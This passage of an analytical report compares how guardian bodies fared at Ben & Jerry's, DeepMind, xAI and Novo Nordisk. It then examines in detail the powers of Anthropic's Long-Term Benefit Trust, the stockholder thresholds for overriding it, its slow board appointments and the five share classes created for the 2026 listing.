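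In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over the dispute with Ben & Jerry's board. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake. Fried and Reiter suspect that it arranged the spin-off partly to escape the board. That was almost certainly not its only motive, since the spin-off covered a whole division in which the Magnum brand outsold Ben & Jerry's.

According to the directors' brief, Magnum had told investors that the unusual governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change. Within days of the spin-off, Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for directors, including a new code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted past service. Mittal lost her seat at once, and two other directors were to leave by the end of the year. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the board's eight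 members had gone by late January 2026, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever.

The merger agreement forbids the owner to "remove" an independent director without a written request from the others. Magnum says these directors became "ineligible" and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026). The directors call this removal under another name. The dispute is much like the one at The Trade Desk, where a clause about amending the charter did not cover replacing it through a conversion. If Magnum's reading prevails, a guardian protected against dismissal also needs protection against new qualifications for its job. Ronald Soiefer, while Unilever's chief counsel, said of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock", but a retroactive term limit does almost exactly that.

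On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry’s." He let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules, so it is still undecided whether disqualifying them amounted to removing them. Two claims about missed payments also survived, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

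In April 2000, Food Online (2000) reported that two members of the board would be able to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. They were probably the two whom Meadowbrook Lane named. If so, the board lost the members who had an explicit right to sue long before it needed them, because Fried and Reiter describe a later board with nine Class I directors, two Unilever appointees and no Meadowbrook seats.

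Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and signalled that it meant to replace the foundation. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*, reports that the new directors have experience in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had appointed them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors may be sincere about the mission, but a guardian that owes its seats to the owner is less independent than one that picks its own successors.

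Mittal is suing both companies for defamation, while Magnum accuses her of abusive conduct and of fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). In July the foundation said its operations were at risk unless its funding was restored, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum at the start of December, according to Brady (*The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, 2026).

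### DeepMind: a guardian that never came into being

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. Its founders secured a promise of an ethics board, then spent years asking for much more. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought an independent legal structure because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI, and that they had considered a form used by nonprofit groups. DeepMind's leaders told staff about the plan in 2017 and, in April 2021, told them Google had ended the talks.

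DeepMind's guardian therefore never had any legal power for Google to overcome. Google has not explained its decision in any detail, but the founders were clearly in a weak position. They had already sold the company and depended on Google for money and computing power. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off a debt of about £1.1 billion. Its researchers could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff later did, but they would have needed another backer with comparable computing power, which might well have wanted control too. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

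Ben & Jerry's got its board because the terms were negotiated while Unilever still wanted something from the sellers, whereas DeepMind's founders left the most important terms until after the sale, when Google could refuse them.

### xAI: a status that its owners could drop

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, but gave it no separate guardian. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had given up the status by May 9, 2024, so the public learned of the change about 15 months late. During those months, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. In spring 2025, Fan and Nguyen still grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose structures grew out of concern about AI safety.

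Nevada's rules resemble a model statute under which shareholders with two thirds of the votes must approve such a change. xAI was a private company and did not publish the vote. No outside body had a veto, so the people whom the commitment was supposed to restrain could end it themselves. There is no sign that any investor objected.

The secrecy is arguably more worrying than the ease of the change, because customers, employees or regulators who rely on a company's legal form can hardly object to losing it until they know it has gone. A requirement to announce such a change in advance would have placed almost no burden on xAI.

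### Novo Nordisk: a foundation with the votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charitable foundation, controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Through a holding company, it owns about 28% of the shares but has about 77% of the votes, because its shares include a special class with extra votes. It can therefore elect directors without other investors' support.

In 2025 the foundation used that power. Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value since the previous year's peak as its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it in obesity drugs. The board proposed adding some new directors while keeping most of the old ones, but the foundation wanted a larger and faster change. On October 21 the company announced that the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would step down because they could not agree with the foundation. On November 14 shareholders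 elected replacements, including a new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who also chaired the foundation and had once been Novo Nordisk's chief executive. Some outside investors disliked the concentration of power but did not have the votes to prevent it.

The foundation's formal authority prevailed in less than four weeks, but the dispute was about how to run a drug company more successfully. The foundation is an owner as well as a guardian. It wanted the share price to recover, as the other investors did, and it depends on the company's dividends to pay for its grants. For this reason, Fried and Reiter leave Novo Nordisk out of their small set of companies with a sharp conflict between guardians and investors. The episode is good evidence that a majority of votes is enough to overcome a reluctant board, but much weaker evidence that a foundation would win if it wanted to give up a profitable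 product and the investors and staff were united against it.

### Do foundation-owned companies last?

Novo Nordisk is one of many companies controlled by foundations. They are especially common in Denmark, where foundations also control the brewer Carlsberg and, through a holding company, the shipping group A.P. Moller-Maersk. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared companies listed in Copenhagen and found that the foundation-owned ones did no worse than the others. Economists might expect them to do badly, because nobody at the top stands to get rich from good management.

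Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018) found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that Danish companies owned by foundations kept their owners for longer, replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. An often-quoted figure from this line of research is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of other companies.

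This is encouraging, but the comparison is biased because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already doing well. A foundation with most of the votes can also refuse every takeover, which by itself lengthens survival in any study that counts a takeover as the end of a company. Most importantly, these studies measure whether the company and its ownership last, so a foundation could keep control for a century without once putting its mission ahead of profit and still count as a success.

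### Votes, vetoes and people who can leave

| Company | What the guardian had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Contractual veto and self-chosen directors, but no shares | Owner transferred the disputed business, and its successor disqualified the directors |
| DeepMind | Nothing binding | Google ended the talks |
| xAI | A benefit status, with no separate guardian | The company dropped the status without announcing it |
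| Novo Nordisk | About 77% of the votes | The foundation replaced seven directors |

The Novo Nordisk foundation prevailed using its majority of votes, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's relied on a contract and lost. A majority of votes is useful partly because its holder does not depend on anyone else to honour it. The Ben & Jerry's directors had to go to court each time Unilever or Magnum read the agreement differently, and the owner's decision stood while they waited. But the foundation's position also broadly matched investors' financial interests, which was certainly not true of the Ben & Jerry's directors, so its one success cannot show whether the votes or that match explains the outcome.

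Staff played a smaller part in these cases than at OpenAI. Novo Nordisk would have kept its patents and factories even if its scientists had quit over the new board. At Ben & Jerry's, some important people sided with the guardian. Stever allegedly lost his job for cooperating with the directors, and Greenfield quit during the dispute. Neither departure stopped the owner, because making ice cream does not depend on a few hundred people with rare skills, as developing AI does. Employees at an AI developer can therefore do more to hinder or help a guardian.

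Guardians were easiest to bypass where the owner controlled the assets. Unilever could hand over Ben & Jerry's Israeli business without changing the written powers of Ben & Jerry's board. Any guardian whose veto covers only a list of managers' decisions risks being bypassed in the same way. A foundation that elects the directors has a better chance of stopping such a deal, because those directors would have to approve it.

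This evidence comes from very few cases, and they are not a representative sample. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the four companies in this section, only Ben & Jerry's is therefore a close match for OpenAI and Anthropic, and its dispute over a political boycott is quite different from a decision to hold back a dangerous model. The cases also differ in so many ways, including the law that governs them and the size of the guardian's stake, that nobody can isolate the effect of any one feature.

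Publicity also biases this set of cases. Ben & Jerry's became a famous example of a guardian because its arrangement broke down in public. If the directors had renewed Zinger's licence in 2021, few people outside Vermont would have heard of them, and their 20 quiet years might have been taken as a sign either that the arrangement worked or that they had given in. The Danish studies are biased in the opposite direction, because they leave out companies whose founders never built something worth giving to a foundation. A better test would follow every company with a guardian from the day it adopted one, and would record the disputes that ended in private. No such list exists for companies whose mission conflicts with profit, and it would so far include only three companies, too few to be much use.

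## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from 2023 to September 2026: what the documents let stockholders change

Unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, Anthropic's trustees hold stock. Their Class T shares let them elect most of Anthropic's directors, so they can change who oversees the company without having to ask an owner to honour a contract. But Anthropic also gave its other stockholders a way to alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. It is hard to tell how easily they could have used it before the company prepared for its stock market listing. Anyone can order the charter from the State of Delaware, but the crucial clause is probably in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic kept private.

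### From a committee to a majority of the board

The documents for Anthropic's Series A, a funding round in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the legal design and chose suitable people. When its Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave all of that stock to the Trust. It also created a board seat for investors in the Series C and later rounds.

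Class T stock gives its holder power over the board but no economic rights and no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's registration statement. The pseudonymous writer loops reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the Trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. This did not change the Trust's power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class regardless of how many shares it has.

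That right grew in steps, from one of the board's five seats to two and then three. The charter set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME reviewed the charter in May 2024 and interviewed Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel. It reported that the Trust would have the right to two seats from July 2024 and three from November. The money raised from investors had moved the Trust's right to fill a majority of seats forward by two and a half years.

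Anthropic said it was going slowly because it wanted room to correct an experimental structure and because it thought young companies work best when few parties have a say in governing them.

Five trustees exercise the Trust's rights. A Delaware trust institution also serves as an administrative trustee, with narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware law. The five trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain as a way to have trustees re-evaluated often by their peers. Short terms also make it easy for the other trustees to drop a difficult colleague by declining to re-elect that person.

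The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This puts the trustees in a better position than OpenAI's outside directors in 2023, who relied on what the chief executive chose to tell them. The usefulness of this right depends on the trustees knowing what to ask for.

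Anthropic must also notify the Trust before it takes certain major steps. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from Delaware in June 2024 and described it in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. From July 2024, the company had to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted he did not know how much that would burden Anthropic. By September 2026, according to loops, the notice rules also covered the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model.

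Notice gives the trustees time to react but no veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. Under the charter, the Trust could do so only by persuading the directors or replacing them in time.

### Three routes to an amendment

In October 2023, Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust Agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all used the same procedures for changes that could materially alter the Trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change alone.

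The lawyers did not explain why the directors' route would close. It was probably because trustees who had chosen most of the directors would have been on both sides of the agreement. They could have extended their own powers with the help of a friendly board, and the stockholders would have had no say. On the timetable TIME reported, this route closed in November 2024.

Anthropic had justified the stockholders' route by the novelty of the structure. The lawyers also mentioned novelty, but they called the route "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" which protected stockholders' interests. The lawyers' description is more revealing, because the trustees would usually agree to fix a rule that simply worked badly. Stockholders need to act alone only when the trustees object, which could easily happen in a dispute over a profitable but dangerous model. Economists can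 defend this kind of clause as a check on trustees, but it still gives power over the trustees to the people whose interests they may have to oppose.

The lawyers linked the increase in the required supermajority to Anthropic's growing experience with the Trust and to the need for firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

### Was the Trust powerless?

Outsiders could not judge this arrangement without knowing how large the supermajority had to be. Stein-Perlman made this complaint in May 2024, before he had the charter, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on his blog AI Lab Watch. He suspected that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held enough shares to reach the threshold easily. He also pointed out that the power could matter even if stockholders never used it, because trustees who knew about it might avoid doing anything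 stockholders disliked.

Stein-Perlman also argued that Anthropic could easily have published a few percentages, so it probably kept them private because they would look bad. His suspicion was reasonable, but the silence was not strong evidence, since companies often keep contracts with investors confidential out of habit. He could imagine good reasons for another group to have power over the trustees, for instance if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate.

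Later that month, TIME reported Israel's statement that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count towards the supermajority. The same was true of the holders of Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed. The largest outside investors could therefore not vote to remove the Trust, though they might still apply other kinds of pressure.

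Israel had also given investors a different reason to think the Trust was weak. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Israel told them it could not. One reason he gave was that directors elected by the Trust owe fiduciary duties to Anthropic's stockholders. TIME concluded that these directors would probably be unable to do anything so drastic, and that they would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board.

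As a matter of law, this seems overstated. Boards with ordinary duties to stockholders often dismiss chief executives, and the directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than most. Directors elected by the trustees also have different incentives, because they can lose their seats if they disappoint the trustees. Israel's assurance may still have had an effect, since investors who have heard that a guardian will never do something are likely to fight harder if it does.

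### The charter's threshold

The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained contained the missing percentages. It defined a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which he read as the stockholder vote needed to change the charter's provisions on the Trust. Stockholders could reach it in two ways. The first required separate approval from three groups: the founders, the holders of Series A preferred stock, and the holders of other voting preferred stock. The second required at least 75% of all the voting power, later raised to 85%. Neither count included non-voting preferred stock, and the Trust's own shares did not count towards the total.

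| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate votes (all three needed)** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | At least 75% |
| **Or a single count** | | |
| All voting power except Class T | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The higher figures applied from "the one-year anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date". The phase-in ended in November 2024, when the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, so the higher figures took effect in November 2025.

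In the charter, the required supermajorities rose once, a year after the phase-in ended. The company's public description had suggested a more gradual increase, with the supermajorities rising along with the Trust's power. AI Lab Watch called that description "odd and misleading" if it referred to this rule. The Trust therefore had only the weaker protection during its first year with the right to a board majority. For Series A stock, the threshold fell slightly, from a majority to "at least fifty percent", which an exact half satisfies.

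A change to the charter's provisions on the Trust also needed the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that meant four directors, so any two could block it. Once the Trust had filled its three seats, this would have been a strong defence, because at least two of its directors would have had to vote against the body that elected them. But until May 2025 the Trust had only one director in place, who could not have blocked an amendment alone.

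By Stein-Perlman's account, these special votes protected only the articles on Class T stock and on amendments. The company's purpose is in a different article, and Anthropic has already reworded it once. Willison (2026) compared the versions Stein-Perlman had collected. The first, from 2021, committed the company to developing AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while every later version up to 2024 refers to humanity's long-term benefit. The rewording is probably harmless, but the Trust's purpose mirrors the company's, and Delaware law probably gives Class T no separate vote on a change to the company's purpose. The trustees' best protection against a worse rewording would be the directors they elect, because the board must start any amendment.

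Stein-Perlman first thought the article on the board's composition was another loophole, because if the company could rewrite it by an ordinary vote, it could perhaps reduce the Trust's share of the seats. He then decided that a different clause closed the loophole by forbidding Anthropic to take power away from the holder of Class T stock. His post did not discuss mergers or conversions, which matter a great deal after the ruling on The Trade Desk. He also cautioned that he had no legal training for finding hidden flaws.

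### Who could have blocked an override

Stockholders could have used the separate votes instead of trying to reach the very high figure of 85%, and might have needed far fewer votes in total. Anthropic did not publish its stockholders' voting power, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the stockholders had 100 votes: 28 for the founders, 10 for Series A stock, 40 for other voting preferred stock, and 22 for employees and anyone else with voting common stock.

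Before November 2025, the separate votes would have passed with 15 of the founders' votes, 6 from Series A and 21 from the other preferred stock, a total of 42 out of 100. After November 2025, they would have passed with 21, 5 and 30, a total of 56. Section 242 would still have required a majority of all the votes and the board's approval to amend the charter. However, section 242 does not govern a trust agreement, and the lawyers had written that the Trust Agreement used the same amendment procedures as the charter.

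Either method was enough, so the Trust's supporters would have had to defeat both to save it. Under the November 2025 rules, this example would have worked out as follows.

| Group | Votes | Needed to defeat the separate votes | Needed to defeat the single count | Could the group stop an override alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 28 | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| Series A holders | 10 | 6 | 16 | No |
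| Other voting preferred holders | 40 | 11 | 16 | Yes |
| Employees and other common holders | 22 | Impossible | 16 | No |

The separate votes in the last row counted only common stock that the founders held, so employees with ordinary voting shares could not take part in them. If the founders and investors had agreed to set the trustees aside, employees could not have blocked it by voting, however many shares they had.

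The founders' power to block an override depended on their share of the voting power, which Anthropic did not disclose. By voting together, they could always defeat the separate votes, but they could defeat the single count only if they held more than 15% of the voting power. They may well have held that much, partly because so many investors had no votes. For example, if founders owned 12% of all the shares and non-voting investors owned 30%, the founders would have 12 of every 70 votes, or about 17%.

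Stein-Perlman could not work out who held the votes, because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not. He still wrote later that he tentatively considered the threshold "super reasonable". That view and the view that the Trust is powerless can be partly reconciled, because the threshold protected the Trust well against outside investors acting without the founders but very little against founders and investors acting together. A similar alliance formed at OpenAI in 2023, when the chief executive, the main investor and the staff were all on the same side.

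Issuing new stock could also shift ownership. By October 2026, according to loops, a simple majority of the board could issue more stock within the charter's limits, although some issuances triggered protections for existing holders unless the investors' director approved. New voting shares could have diluted a blocking group until it could no longer block a change. Once the Trust's directors held a board majority, they could have refused such an issuance, provided they noticed that it would have this effect.

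### The agreement nobody could read

These calculations all assume that stockholders who met the charter's threshold could make changes without the trustees' consent. The threshold may instead have been an extra requirement for changes the trustees had already accepted.

In 2024, Stein-Perlman read the charter to mean that Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take power away from its holder before then. He called this reading crazy because it conflicted with an amendment clause that seemed to allow exactly that. Delaware law also ordinarily gives such stock a separate class vote, so even 85% of the other votes might not have been enough to remove that power.

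loops examined the version that Anthropic filed in September 2026 and came to a firmer conclusion, that nothing in it let other stockholders override the Trust. A clause did allow the conversion of Class T stock into ordinary common stock, but this required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. The post therefore infers that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the Trust Agreement.

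This inference is probably right. Anthropic and its lawyers had both described the stockholders' route in public, so the power was in some document at the time. TIME had attributed it to the incorporation documents, and a later amendment could have removed it from them, but the simpler explanation is that it was mainly in the Trust Agreement from the beginning. The agreement could, for example, have required the trustees to consent to a conversion once enough stockholders had voted for one. The charter would then look secure because it would still require the trustees' consent, but they could not refuse it. Fried and Reiter, the legal scholars who compared Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, also think a supermajority of investors can end the Trust, a power that Fortune (2026) called a kill switch.

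If this is how it worked, the requirement for 75% of the board was much less useful than it appeared. It protected the Trust against charter amendments, but the lawyers' description of the stockholders' route does not mention the board. The voting thresholds were probably the same in both documents, since the lawyers called the procedures harmonised, but they were describing the position in October 2023 and the parties could have changed the agreement since.

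The charter mentions another private contract, a Voting Agreement, to which the Trust appears to be a party, and loops thinks it could oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. A third contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, listed decisions that, under earlier versions of the charter, needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. A full set of three Trust-elected directors would have made up 60% of a five-member board, just too few to approve those decisions alone. Outsiders do not know whether dismissing the chief executive was one of them. The September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule. According to Bilanz, the Trust Agreement's own rules were still undisclosed in late October 2026. The company and some groups of stockholders also have a separate right to enforce the Trust, which may be a routine feature of Delaware law.

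Secrecy about these contracts hurts the Trust as well as the public. The Trust can deter Anthropic from a bad decision only if people believe it would survive the resulting dispute. If Anthropic's critics could not tell how secure the trustees were, many of its employees presumably could not either.

### How the Trust used its right to elect directors

The trustees' main power was to fill seats on the board, and they were slow to use it.

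| Seat | Right available from | Director |
|---|---|---|
| First | Autumn 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 |
| Third | November 2024 | Probably Chris Liddell, February 13, 2026 |
| Fourth (on a board of seven) | Not public | Vas Narasimhan, April 14, 2026 |

Kreps ran Confluent, a data company, and Hastings co-founded Netflix. Liddell is a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and Narasimhan runs the drug maker Novartis. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it said that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. By then, the Trust had had the right to appoint a majority for 17 months.

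It is unclear which directors the company was counting. Anthropic had not said that the Trust appointed Liddell, which is an odd omission when the Trust is an oversight body. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, at first assumed that it had, but then thought it more likely that the company was counting Daniela Amodei, its own president. In October 2026, loops assigned Liddell to the Trust by elimination, since common stockholders elected two directors (Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive) and preferred stockholders elected one, the investor Yasmin Razavi. This is the more natural reading, since the Trust had four of the seven seats.

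The Trust-elected majority on Anthropic's board lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22, 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest. That left six directors, three elected by the Trust and three by other stockholders. Under the charter, the chief executive has an extra vote to break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest in the matter. If the two groups had split over whether to release a model, Dario Amodei could have decided the vote. He would have had a conflict, and so no extra vote, on a motion to dismiss him, but a motion with three votes out of six fails anyway. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees gave up the practical benefit of the majority that Anthropic had designed the Trust to have.

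The Trust had still not filled the seat at the end of October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. This five-month delay is hard to attribute to bad luck with one candidate, because the Trust had also taken about eight months to fill its first seat, ten to fill its second and at least 15 to fill its third. Still, five months is not very long to search for a director of one of the world's most valuable companies, and a candidate may need time to sell shares in competitors or leave another post.

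The Trust has also had trouble keeping its seats full. The first five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation; Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, who also ran nonprofits; Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano resigned before taking a government post in April 2024. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025. On January 21, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson were leaving and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, was joining. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July.

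Cuéllar left the Trust in August, after a short tenure, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). That left three trustees until the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But Anthropic designed the Trust so that its members would have no financial interest in the company, and a trustee who can move straight into a senior post there may have one. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would remove most of the concern.

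The changes also altered the trustees' expertise. Stein-Perlman worried that the members with expertise in AI safety had left and that nobody with similar expertise had replaced them. Kingston thought the trustees of mid-2026 were well equipped to deal with foreign policy and economic disruption but less so with the risk of losing control of an AI system, although Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance, not AI safety. All four directors it appointed to the board made their names as business executives, which fits that view.

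That may be less of a weakness than it seems. The directors who dismissed Altman knew a lot about AI risk, and Sutskever blamed their failure partly on inexperience as a board. Someone who has run Netflix or Novartis has probably dealt with determined executives and angry investors. But such directors may not recognise when to intervene, or may rely on the company's staff to tell them.

### What silence can mean

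There is no public record of stockholders using their power to override the Trust before the listing, or of the trustees removing a director or opposing a company decision. This does not show that the override was harmless, because stockholders would have had no reason to vote if the trustees avoided every decision that might provoke them. The record would also look the same if the trustees and the founders agreed about what Anthropic should do, or if the trustees won arguments in private. Anthropic describes the trustees as advisers to the board and management as well as electors of directors, and good advice is seldom made public.

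The slow appointments are more informative, because fear of the stockholders does not explain them well. Few investors would have objected more to a former Microsoft finance chief in November 2024 than they did in 2026. The trustees had a clear right to fill the seats and could have done so with almost no political backlash, yet they left them empty for months. The delays more likely had ordinary causes, such as trustees busy with other jobs, a demanding search or a feeling that there was no hurry. Those would be a problem under any amendment clause, and trustees who take a year to fill a seat in quiet times might struggle to replace a director within five days of an important notice.

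The most useful missing evidence is an account of a real disagreement between the trustees and management, such as a case where the trustees elected a candidate whom management disliked. The trustees could publish one without revealing commercial secrets.

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a new class of shares that would give the founders control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. At the time, three of the Trust's five trustee positions were filled, and one of its four board seats was empty.

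## How Anthropic's stock market listing moved the power to override

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Until then, its founders could probably have overridden the Trust with the help of investors from its private funding rounds. The listing gave the seven co-founders a majority of the general stockholder vote, gave employees their own class of stock, and ended the earlier investors' separate votes. The Trust still elects most of the directors, but its ability to keep that power in a serious dispute now seems to depend on the founders and staff.

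### An amendment that voters had reason to approve

A company has to amend its charter to create a new class of stock like the founders', so the listing involved using the amendment power. The founders had never had extra votes before. Planning for the new stock was under way by August, when The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim was to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure.

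The request to stockholders, which The Information reported on September 24, followed the model of Palantir, a data analysis company whose founders keep control through special shares. According to a Reuters summary in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic's founders would have 50.1% of the vote on most corporate matters, with the significant exception of board elections, as long as three of them kept a minimum number of shares. Employees would get their own class of stock that would let them break ties on some issues.

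In October the company separately asked to put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Together with earlier pledges by founders and employees, this would dedicate about 20% of the shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

The stockholders must have approved the founders' share, since Delaware law required their vote and the listing went ahead with the share in place. They had good reason to approve it, because investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and a listing would make their shares much easier to sell. Stockholders who disliked the founders' new power had to weigh it against the risk of delaying the listing. Approval rules offer less protection when a change comes just before something voters badly want. Investors who bought shares in the offering had no vote on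 the terms, though they could read them before buying.

The directors elected by the Trust could probably have stopped the amendment, because the board had to propose it and they were three of the six directors then serving. Dario Amodei could probably not have used his tie-breaking vote, because he stood to gain from the founders' new share. So at least one of the Trust's directors probably supported the change. The trustees may have trusted seven founders they knew more than public shareholders. That is a reasonable judgement, but the amendment made the Trust more dependent on the founders' goodwill.

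### Five classes of common stock

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, and the final prospectus followed in November. The share structure has five classes, all common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | A full share of profits |
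| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | Nothing |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | Nothing |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | Nothing |

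The public can buy only Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't change this, because the class as a whole never gets more than 49.9% of the vote.

The largest outside investors have even less of a vote. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Both hold Class N shares. Alongside the public sale, Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of Class N. Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but they generally convert to Class A shares, which carry votes, when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

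The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are also Class N, so it cannot vote to protect the Trust. Even if it could, 5% would be a small block.

Since February 2026, the Trust's one Class T share has given it the right to elect four of the seven directors. The share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, two of the Trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and a third, Reed Hastings, is the lead independent director.

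A diagram in Zinner's article, based on the final prospectus, includes an "additional approval requirement" for one of the Trust's four seats but does not show who gives the approval. If the founders or the other directors give it, the Trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself, a minority. Zinner shares the article's byline with a bot, so this point needs checking against the prospectus.

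The trustees can re-elect one another without limit. Before they appoint anyone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. A listed company would usually need independent directors on that committee, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic is one because the Trust elects most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The notice gives her a chance to object to a future trustee before the appointment, though it does not give her a veto.

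### The founders' share

A limited liability company, the Founder LLC, holds the single Class F share. Its members are the seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The founders decide as a group how to cast the share's 50.1% of the general vote, which covers the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

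The founders can fill all three board seats even if every other Class A holder objects, so outside investors no longer have a seat of their own.

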